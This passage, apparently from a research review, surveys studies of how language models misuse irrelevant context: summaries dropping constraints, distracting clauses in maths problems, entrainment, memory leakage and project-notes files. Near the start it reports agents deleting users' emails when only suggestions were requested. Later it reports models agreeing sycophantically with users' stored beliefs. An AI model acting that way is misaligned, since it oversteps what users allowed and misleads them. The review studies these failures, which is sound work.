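The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the instruction (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. That is still a lot when the instruction is in the latest message, so its omission from the summary can't be the whole explanation. In at least one case the summary also changed the task from a request for suggestions to a plan to delete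 promotional emails.

The researchers then inserted 15 side constraints into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them, though GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. The best method kept only 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in programming sessions. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more of the constraints, about 90% in one setting where the text was a tenth as long.

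This omits a requirement before the model starts to write its next reply, but it could also lead to over-inclusion. A summary of a long conversation about dinner might keep the twelve ingredients, because they describe the state of the task, and drop "no need to use everything". The model would then have the full list without the permission to leave anything out. Wang and colleagues didn't test that case, but their remedy would suit it. They had a separate program collect the side constraints and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

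## Do models use facts that the answer does not need, and why?

Unnecessary items are easier to identify in school maths problems than in recipes. Whether carrots belong in a chicken dinner is partly a matter of taste, so someone has to judge each recipe. In a maths problem, anyone can work out which facts the answer depends on. If a researcher adds an irrelevant fact, a model that uses it will usually get the wrong number.

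### An extra sentence in a sum

Shi, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), they added plausible-sounding but irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) gives an example. Steve is 5'6" and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The answer is 66 + 6 = 72 regardless of Mary's height, but mentioning her could mislead a model.

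Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote extra facts that were harder to dismiss. They called the resulting problems GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

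Models made similar mistakes elsewhere, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Accuracy fell for every model tested. It fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and still fell significantly for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time.

The kiwi problem is slightly unfair. The word "but" suggests that the size matters, and a listener who assumes that speakers say only what is relevant will look for a reason, such as Oliver throwing the small ones away. Still, the question is how many kiwis he has, and nothing in the problem indicates that he threw any away. The models seem to have treated the size as relevant because it was mentioned. A model might put jam in a chicken dinner for the same reason, if jam is among the ingredients it is given.

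Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. Similarly, the recipe datasets described earlier list only ingredients that the recipe uses, since the lists come from finished recipes.

School pupils may pick up the habit in a similar way. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes a problem in which pupils are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and must work out the captain's age. Pupils who answer 36 have added up the animals. They may know that this makes no sense, but believe that a maths problem doesn't have to make sense and that the teacher expects a number. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld called this the "suspension of sensemaking". Ordinary schoolwork encourages it because a typical problem includes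 few numbers beyond those needed for the answer, so pupils who use every number usually do well.

Unlike the kiwi problem, the captain's age problem contains no useful numbers, so the right response is to say that it has no answer. Models may also make their mistake for a different reason than the pupils do. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted their results as a sign that models can't reason, but the pupils' mistake shows that this kind of error can have other causes.

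Some of their other evidence for that interpretation has since weakened. They had rewritten 100 GSM8K problems 50 times each with new names and numbers, and reported that models did worse on the new versions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this with 20 of the original 25 models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which accounted for half of the remaining effects. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats tested.

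Długosz and colleagues left the irrelevant-fact problems out of their study, so the kiwi result still holds. But there is less reason to see it as one sign of a general failure to reason.

### The number or what it seems to mean

A model might subtract the five small kiwis because the prompt contains an unused 5, or because the clause sounds like a reason to subtract. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separated these possibilities. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their problems, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new distracting clauses and picked the most suitable ones by hand. For each one, they then wrote a matching filler clause that used the same number only as description, as if the kiwi problem had mentioned that Oliver was wearing a shirt with a 5 on it. Another set of fillers had no numbers.

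The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of added clause lowered accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning. Without an added clause, Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the problems and Gemma 2 9B solved 85.9%.

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with a number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distracting clause with the same number | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
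| Relevant clause that adds a step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Extra words alone did almost no harm. An unused number did some, but in every model it accounted for less than a third of the loss from the distracting clause. Most of that loss came from what the clause seemed to mean. The distracting clause also did far more harm than a clause that added a step to the solution.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where inside Llama errors arise. Llama processes text through a series of 80 layers. They argue that it solves a word problem in four stages, by removing the story, planning the operations, filling in the numbers and computing the result. In a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells eggs, the plan would be (laid − eaten − baked) × price, and the next stage would turn it into (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.

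To find where the error arises, they took problems that Llama solved with the filler clause but got wrong with the distracting one. They copied Llama's internal state from the filler version into the distracting version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully corrected the answer, but it had only a tenth of the effect by layer 36, by which point the wrong plan was already in place. This fits the kiwi example, where the models read every number correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes, but planned a subtraction that the problem didn't call for.

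The planning depends on *attention heads*, the components that decide which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each point. Qu and Gomes found 134 heads whose reading of the distracting clause pushed against using it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of the same number of random heads elsewhere in the model corrected 19%, so some of the wrong answers were easy to change. Strangely, doubling the output of the heads that pushed towards using the clause corrected 33%. All these heads seem to do ordinary planning too, because when the researchers switched them off, Llama solved only 2% of the plain problems it had solved before.

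All three models date from 2024, and the researchers chose clauses that were hard to ignore, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a page of ordinary background would mislead a current assistant. Some newer models can resist faulty material in a prompt. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which gave models flawed worked solutions to maths problems, Gemini 3 Flash detected an error, without specifying what it was, and still reached the right answer. Other models carried on despite contradictions.

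### Averages that hide changed answers

On average, newer models also seem to perform about as well when the irrelevant material is meaningless. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each question, they compared 20 answers given with the made-up words to 20 given without them. They turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting for models where it can't be turned off.

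Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. Across N questions,

average change = (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 40% to 70% on another, the average change is zero, but the instability is 30 points. The researchers also measured the average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions. They subtracted the effect of random variation between answers from both figures. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

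| Model | Accuracy without added words | Average change | Instability | Fall on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the models run without reasoning, though the study predates GPT-6 Astra. Different models changed their answers on different questions, so a developer can't just remove the questions that cause trouble or learn from another model's failures. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect.

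Reasoning reduces the problem a lot. Even low reasoning effort brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

This is weak evidence about over-inclusion, because the study measures how much added text disturbs a model's answers, and a model can't work made-up words into an answer about chemistry. More natural material had similar effects, though, and a history of other questions from the same test caused the most instability of the four kinds of context the researchers compared. They also followed Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, through its training. Its instability rose when developers trained it on example answers and again when they trained it on people's preferences between answers, even as its test scores improved.

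### Words that become likelier because they are there

Part of the explanation may be simpler than planning. Niu and colleagues tested contextual entrainment by giving a model a short context and then a question. For example, the model read that bananas are white on the inside, and then had to say what colour mangoes are on the inside. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "orange", the right answer, and "white", the word from the context, with and without the banana sentence.

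The word from the context became more likely in every model, even when the context came from an unrelated subject or was a single random word, such as "Promotion". Relevance can't explain this increase, but meaning does affect its size. False statements such as "bananas are green" raised the probability of their words more than true statements did.

The context can make a distracting word much more likely and still leave it improbable. Without the context, these words typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The context could multiply that by 10 to 100.

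To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B an on/off switch. They trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. The table shows the effect on the logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. A word whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as likely.

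| Questions about capital cities | Right answer's lead in score | Average rank of the distracting word |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| With distracting context | 7.69 | 38 |
| With distracting context, 36 heads off | 13.20 | 1,290 |

With the distracting context, the odds in favour of the right answer fell from about 47,000:1 to about 2,200:1, but the right answer still ranked first. The odds were lower for other subjects. For the inside colours of fruit, they were only about 2.6:1 with distracting context.

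Switching off the heads did little damage to the model's other abilities. With one example to follow, its accuracy on a translation task fell from 74.4% to 73.0%. But each subject had its own set of 30 to 110 heads, so switching off one set would not stop entrainment for every subject.

### Larger models and whole sentences

Niu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured the effect across the sizes of Cerebras-GPT, another older family. As the models grew, the increase in a distracting word's score fell from 7.06 to 3.90 for related contexts and from 9.69 to 2.30 for false ones, but rose from 3.02 to 4.61 for irrelevant contexts and from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. These figures suggest that an irrelevant item in a list would affect larger models more.

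Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and measured how much more likely a model was to write a sentence because the same sentence was already in the prompt. Including an opinion statement in the prompt raised its probability by a factor of about 50 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 29 in the largest. The prompt sentence's influence on other sentences grew with model size. Larger models are less inclined to repeat a sentence from the prompt and more inclined to write something on a similar theme.

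These shifts changed the models' answers. When a true but irrelevant fact came before the question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only to continue text, fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell from 79.2% to 73.0%, and that of the corresponding version of Mistral 7B didn't fall at all. Assistants are also trained to follow instructions, so the figures for base models probably exaggerate how much irrelevant facts affect assistants.

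Liu and Chu also asked models questions about values, such as how important family is, after stating an opinion on a different topic. When a model would normally have given a supportive answer, it did so 82% of the time after a supportive statement and 73% of the time after an opposing one. This is closer to what a page of personal background might do, because the statement affects the answer without appearing in it.

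Unlike Niu and colleagues, they found some heads that mattered across most subjects. Switching off these heads, 2% to 4% of the total, roughly halved the entrainment. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on average when the prompt contained a distracting fact, but fell by 2.3 points when it did not.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

A distracting word can become more probable even when the right answer's score stays the same. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which the right answer's score also falls. When they put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1, which cuts its odds against any word whose score didn't change to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, but "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably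 because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

Some heads that normally draw on the question attend partly to the irrelevant sentence about computers, and then pass on less information from the question, including "capital" and "Germany". Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads. The researchers found almost no sign that the model treated the computers sentence as evidence against Berlin, which it isn't. None of the twenty strongest intrusion heads was among the entrainment heads, so promoting distracting words and weakening support for the right one seem to be largely separate effects.

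They then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material on four tasks, including 58.5% on the problems from Shi and colleagues. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30.5%, because the larger set included heads that the model needs for useful context. Someone also has to mark which part of the prompt is context, since the method can't identify what is relevant.

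The experiments used base models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. If larger models work in the same way, listing unneeded ingredients could make a recipe worse even when the model uses none of them. For example, the extra ingredients could cause the model to fail to account for spinach that won't last past tonight. A test that only counted the ingredients in the dish would not show that the extra items caused this omission.

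### Could entrainment produce the twelve-ingredient dinner?

Entrainment makes the word "jam" slightly more likely to appear in a recipe, but that doesn't explain how the model fits jam into the dish. To use jam in a glaze, the model also has to combine it with the orange juice, put the glaze on the chicken and adjust the rest of the dish.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a recipe has 20 points at which the model could plausibly name another ingredient, and that without the list the chance of jam at each point is 0.1%. Jam then has a 2% chance of appearing at least once. If listing jam in the prompt raises the chance at each point to 2%, the chance that it appears at least once becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. So entrainment could easily put jam into the occasional dinner. But if the gherkins and the juice have the same chance and the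 three are independent, all three would appear together in only about 4% of dinners, so something else must cause a model to use all twelve items regularly.

The model may use every item more often than the independence assumption predicts. Many recipes begin with a list of ingredients, and once the model has listed "strawberry jam", the method has to use it. The model may also be more likely to copy the next item after copying several in a row. A slight initial tendency to use the items could then lead the model to include them all, though none of these studies tested anything like a recipe.

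The experiments that keep the words the same but change their meaning are stronger evidence against entrainment as the main cause. In Qu and Gomes's problems, the same number did much more harm in a clause that sounded important, although entrainment from the number itself should have been about the same. The "retrieved memories" heading in *RealCompanion*, described earlier, is another example. In both cases, the effect was larger when the item looked important, which suggests that models misread an option as a requirement.

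### Telling a model what to ignore

The simplest remedy is to tell the model it can ignore irrelevant facts, as Shi and colleagues did by adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description" to their prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this instruction is too vague because it doesn't specify which facts are irrelevant, and they propose a method called I³C to identify them.

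I³C first splits a problem into separate facts. A small language model turns each fact into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the method uses to measure how similar the fact is to the question and to the other facts. It flags any fact that scores below 0.5 on either comparison. The main model then judges whether each flagged fact is relevant to solving the problem, and the method adds these judgments to the prompt with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant facts. In the example about Steve, the similarity check flags both Mary's height and the 6 inches that Steve grows, so the main model has to recognize that Steve's growth is relevant.

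The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last row for each model comes from a collection that, according to Wu and colleagues, contains no irrelevant facts.

| Model and problems | Think step by step | "Feel free to ignore" | Step by step with I³C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, two steps | 70.7 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3, more steps | 62.5 | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3, nothing irrelevant | 89.5 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
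| GPT-3.5, two steps | 87.0 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5, more steps | 82.0 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-3.5, nothing irrelevant | 90.3 | 94.4 | 97.8 |

The vague instruction did better than Wu and colleagues' criticism suggests, particularly with GPT-3 on two-step problems. But both prompts helped GPT-3.5 more on problems without irrelevant facts than on problems with them, which raises doubts about how either prompt works. Some of the benefit probably comes from making the model read the problem more carefully, or from the extra text it writes while checking possibly irrelevant facts. GPT-3's larger gains on problems with irrelevant facts are better evidence that the prompts help models ignore those facts.

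Deleting the facts that the model judged irrelevant worked less well than telling it to ignore them. GPT-3.5 solved 89.2% of the two-step problems after deletion and 92.7% with the instruction. Wu and colleagues say this is mainly because the model sometimes judged a necessary fact irrelevant. If the fact is still in the prompt, the model can still use it. Keeping an item out of the prompt prevents entrainment, but it is safe only if the solution doesn't need that item.

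Worked examples have produced mixed results. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight solved problems containing facts that had little to do with the question, which raised its score on the two-step problems to 92.7% without any instruction and to 96.0% with I³C. Mirzadeh and colleagues used eight solved GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra fact, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. They also tried eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra fact, so that the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. This didn't help the main models they examined, although some weaker ones improved a lot. The kiwi-style facts seem more relevant to the question than Mary's height does, which may explain why examples helped in one study and not the other.

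A cook could use I³C's checking step by asking the model which ingredients suit the dinner before it writes the recipe, much as Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each object before making a plan. The check would be harder than in a maths problem, where a fact such as Mary's height is either relevant or not. Mushrooms are relevant to a chicken dinner even though the cook can leave them out.

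## What happens when memories and project notes are always in the prompt?

When an assistant has a memory, software adds facts from earlier conversations to the prompt, usually without showing the user which ones, so the user can no longer keep an irrelevant fact out by not typing it. Programmers create a similar situation when they keep a file of project notes that a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code) reads at the start of every task. In both cases, the memories or notes were written before anyone knew what the next request would be.

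### How a memory gets into the prompt

During or after a conversation, the software has a model write down facts that might be useful later, such as that the user is vegetarian. When the user sends a new message, the software adds some or all of the stored facts to the prompt, and the model answers the combined text. The model doesn't change, and it seems to remember the user only because the prompt includes those facts.

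Systems differ mainly in how they choose the facts. Some retrieve the stored facts closest in meaning to the new message, while others include everything. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of when models should disregard memories, reports that prompts extracted from commercial assistants suggest the second design is common, with the same memories added at the start of every conversation.

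In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, it said it had added the sign because it suited the setting of the photo and "because you've mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before". A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but ChatGPT's summary of Willison's conversations did include that he lived in Half Moon Bay. He told it to "ditch the sign" and got the picture he wanted.

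The sign did no harm, but the same memory feature spoiled an experiment in which Willison was testing how well a model could work out where a photo was taken. He realized that it could infer his location from his earlier chats, and had to start again. His main complaint was the loss of control, because he could read and delete the notes in ChatGPT's older memory feature, but the new summary entered every chat automatically. OpenAI later added a setting that keeps a project's memories within that project.

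Claude's memory worked differently when Willison examined it later. Claude had one tool for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones, and the user could see when Claude called them. With this design, a request for a dog in a costume doesn't have to bring in any memories, but the model has to recognize when a search would help.

### What memory adds to unrelated answers

OP-Bench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, measures how a model's behavior changes when it is given a memory. Its 1,700 questions concern 20 users, whose histories come from an existing collection of long conversations. Of these questions, 418 test irrelevance, where the answer shouldn't mention the user's personal details; 400 test sycophancy, where the model should resist the user's false claims or one-sided views; and 882 test repetition, where different questions should get different answers.

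The irrelevance questions, which have nothing to do with the user's interests, come closest to testing for over-inclusion. In one, a user who often talks about cooking and kitchen tools asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The table gives the scores for 318 such questions. A score of 100 means no answer contained unnecessary personal material. Plain retrieval looks up passages from past conversations, while the other three systems also summarize or organize them.

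| Model | No memory | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 70.9 | 38.3 | 26.9 | 33.7 |

The scores in the first column have to be high, because a model given no information about the user can't mention the user's cooking. Hu and colleagues call this baseline an upper bound, but an assistant without memory would fail whenever the user wanted it to remember something. The low scores in the other columns still reflect real errors, because a question about HTTP gives no reason to mention kitchen tools.

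Hu and colleagues report that adding memory lowered the overall score across all three kinds of question by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without it. But the largest drop for the four models in the table is 53.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with MemU. Even that figure is hard to reproduce from the category scores, which give a drop of about 46% when every question counts equally.

Better recall doesn't explain the differences between the memory systems. On a separate test of whether GPT-4o mini could answer questions about past conversations, MEMOS scored 77.9, plain retrieval 48.7 and Mem0 6.1. Yet Mem0 did much worse than plain retrieval on the irrelevant questions. Evidently, a system can fill answers with personal details even if it is very poor at recalling the ones users ask for.

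Part of the problem arises before the model writes anything. The memory systems retrieved entries even for questions unrelated to anything in the user's history. A stricter similarity check would filter out many of these entries, but it would fail on the 100 "baiting" questions, which resemble the user's interests without being about them. For those questions, the memories MemU retrieved had an average similarity to the question of around 80%.

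Hu and colleagues also found that, per token, the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. The paper calls this "memory hijacking", but attention weights alone don't show that the memories caused the bad answers. In Qu and Gomes's word problems, described earlier, some attention heads attended to the distracting clause but made the model less likely to use it. To show causation, Hu and colleagues would have to reduce the models' attention to the memories and see whether the answers improved.

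### Memories chosen to cause trouble

OP-Bench tested models that were already old when the paper appeared. PersistBench covers 18 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 200 cases, the model should ignore memories from another part of the user's life, and using them counts as *cross-domain leakage*. In another 200, the model should give an objective answer despite the user's stored beliefs. The last 100 require the model to use a memory, so a model can't do well on the whole benchmark by ignoring every memory.

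Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would make models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three models answered, and an LLM judge scored how badly they misused the memories. The researchers then varied the most promising cases and repeated the test. Three other models checked the best ones, and people reviewed every case for realism. The finished cases contain 4 to 16 memories each.

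| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |

The median leakage rate across the 18 models was 53%. This is a poor estimate of how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the search kept the cases that caused failures. The scoring also raises the rate, because each model answered three times and one bad answer counted as a failure. For a median model, the rate for a single answer would be between about 22%, if failures happened at random, and 53%, if the same cases failed every time.

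GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B leaked little, but they also missed or only partly used helpful memories in more than half of the cases that needed them. They seem to have made little use of memories in general, helpful or not. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as much as Llama and almost never missed a helpful memory, so a model can leak little and still use the memories it needs. GPT-5.2 leaked least but failed to fully use some helpful memories.

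When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate. The memories in the prompts were still irrelevant, but they no longer seemed connected to the question. Models failed often when a memory and the question shared a broad theme or a phrase, or when the question was about another person and the model could apply the user's traits to them. A random page of background is therefore likely to cause far fewer failures than these cases suggest. The result also fits misreading better than it fits models reusing whatever words they see, although the swap removed matching words as well as matching themes.

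### Several preferences at once

Feng and colleagues studied what happens as irrelevant preferences accumulate. Their benchmark, RPEval, includes a harder version of the single-preference test described in the first section. Some questions come with three to eight preferences that are all irrelevant, and others mix irrelevant ones with up to three that apply. The model has to label each preference separately.

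People labelled 93% of these preferences correctly, compared with 39% to 56% for the models. People got every label right for 73% of the questions, and no model did so for more than 6%. When every preference was irrelevant, GPT-5 never labelled them all correctly, even though it was instructed to judge whether each one applied. In written answers, the models rarely left out a preference that mattered. They more often restricted an answer to the user's tastes when general suggestions would have been welcome, or gave both tailored and general suggestions when the user needed only one kind.

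Feng and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. With a single preference, the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, at 6%. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1 at 28%, but a comparison of two models from one company can't establish a trend.

The paper attributes most of these failures to contextual entrainment. When a user asked for a present for a cat, an irrelevant preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party. But those words would also become more probable if the model had wrongly treated the preference as relevant, so we can't tell from this example which of the two caused the failure.

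### A shorter memory can help or hurt

*PersonaMem-v3* (August 2026) tests newer models on much longer histories. It builds 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymized social media events, then adds chats, messages and calendars. A full history is about 400,000 tokens long. The model receives all of it in some runs, while in others it first writes a compact profile of the user and only that profile goes into the prompt.

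With the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 85 out of 100 for restraint on general questions that didn't call for personal details, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the history with tools instead, scored 87. These scores look much better than those on OP-Bench, but the questions and grading differ, so they don't show how much models have improved. Cao and colleagues' results, described in the first section, suggest that over-use is still common in models newer than these.

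The compact profile had opposite effects on two of the models. GPT-5.5's average score on three tests of restraint fell from about 75 with the full history to 71 with the profile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from below 60 to about 70. Gemini's main weakness was mentioning private life events, such as a divorce or an illness, when it was supposed to leave them out. In the cases that tested this, it revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history and 6.5% with the profile.

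The researchers swapped the two models' profiles to test whether Gemini had simply written a more discreet one. Gemini showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's profile than with its own, and GPT-5.5 showed less with Gemini's, which suggests that Gemini's profile was not the more discreet one. They suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in a tidy profile as safe to use, whereas Gemini treats it as background. This explanation is a guess, but another experiment shows that the content of the added material matters more than its quantity. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the profile lowered restraint by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for Gemini, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point.

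Memories can also go out of date, so a retrieved fact can match the topic and still be useless. For example, a user who was planning a cruise in spring may have no interest in cruises by autumn, once the trip is over. When GPT-5.5 retrieved short facts through Mem0, it relied on an expired preference in 51.4% of answers on tests for this problem, compared with 25.7% when it used its own compact profile.

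The benchmark also has cases where the assistant may contact the user without being asked. When nothing in the user's data justified a message, GPT-5.5 scored 42 to 48 out of 100 for staying silent, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89. GPT-5.5's unnecessary messages resemble over-inclusion, because access to a calendar and an inbox seems to lead the model to comment on them. However, Claude also stayed silent in many cases where a message would have been useful.

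### Filtering, reasoning and grouping

One remedy is to remove irrelevant memories before they enter the prompt. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing retrieved memories. The most effective methods reduced over-personalization by up to 20%, but they often made the assistant worse at recalling facts from past conversations, by up to 8.5%. Methods that left recall intact reduced over-personalization by at most 6.7%.

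Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory in the prompt and changed only the layout. A language model sorts the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. It can add a heading when none fits, so a fact about the user's husband might go under "family" instead of a vague "personal" heading. The assistant receives the sorted list instead of the usual unsorted one.

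They tested seven models on PersistBench. The table compares the result with methods that remove memories and gives average failure rates before and after each change. Hannoon et al. and Pulipaka et al. tested different sets of models, so small differences between their rows mean little.

| Change | Tested by | Leakage | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only memories with similarity above 0.6 | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
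| Keep only memories with similarity above 0.5 | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% |
| Have another model choose the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Group memories by domain | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% |

The strict similarity filter eliminates leakage by removing nearly everything, including the memories that the user needs. Grouping is the only change here that reduces both errors. It lowered leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points (the paper gives this as a percentage, but the results for individual models show that it is in points). All seven models improved, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 69% to 55%. Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 96.5% to around 95%.

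Grouping takes little effort, but the gain is modest, and nearly half of the cases still failed. It helped most when the question and each memory clearly belonged to one part of the user's life. It helped less with memories that span several parts, such as a health condition that affects someone's work. PersistBench also gives each user at most 16 memories, while a real assistant may have hundreds to sort.

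In Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, the model predicts what the user would have written under each possible intention and compares that with the actual request. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. If they wanted strong rhythms at bedtime, they would probably have mentioned them, so the model can infer that the preference doesn't apply. The method also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the user's history, and picks the one with the best combined rank. This is close to Grice's account of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

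On their benchmark, RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences handled correctly in written answers from 40% to 52%. They also tested it on cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong, and report that it resolved about 80% of them. That figure overstates the benefit, because a plain prompt already handled 55% of the preferences in those cases correctly, compared with 83% for RP-Reasoner. A prompt reminding the model to judge whether each memory applied lowered the figure to 24%. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' tests, where reminders were among the more effective methods, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction will help.

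### Project notes for coding agents

More than 60,000 public software projects have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent receives with every task. The file typically describes how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Much of it consists of instructions, unlike most stored memories, so the agent has a better reason to treat it as a set of requirements.

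*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Of the tasks, 300 came from popular Python projects without such files, so each agent generated its own. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

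The table shows the average change in the success rate. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the files had no effect.

| Comparison | Tasks | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against no file | Popular projects | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Generated file against no file | Lesser-known projects | −2.0 | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file | Lesser-known projects | +2.4 | 0.21 |
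| Developers' file against generated file | Lesser-known projects | +4.4 | 0.038 |

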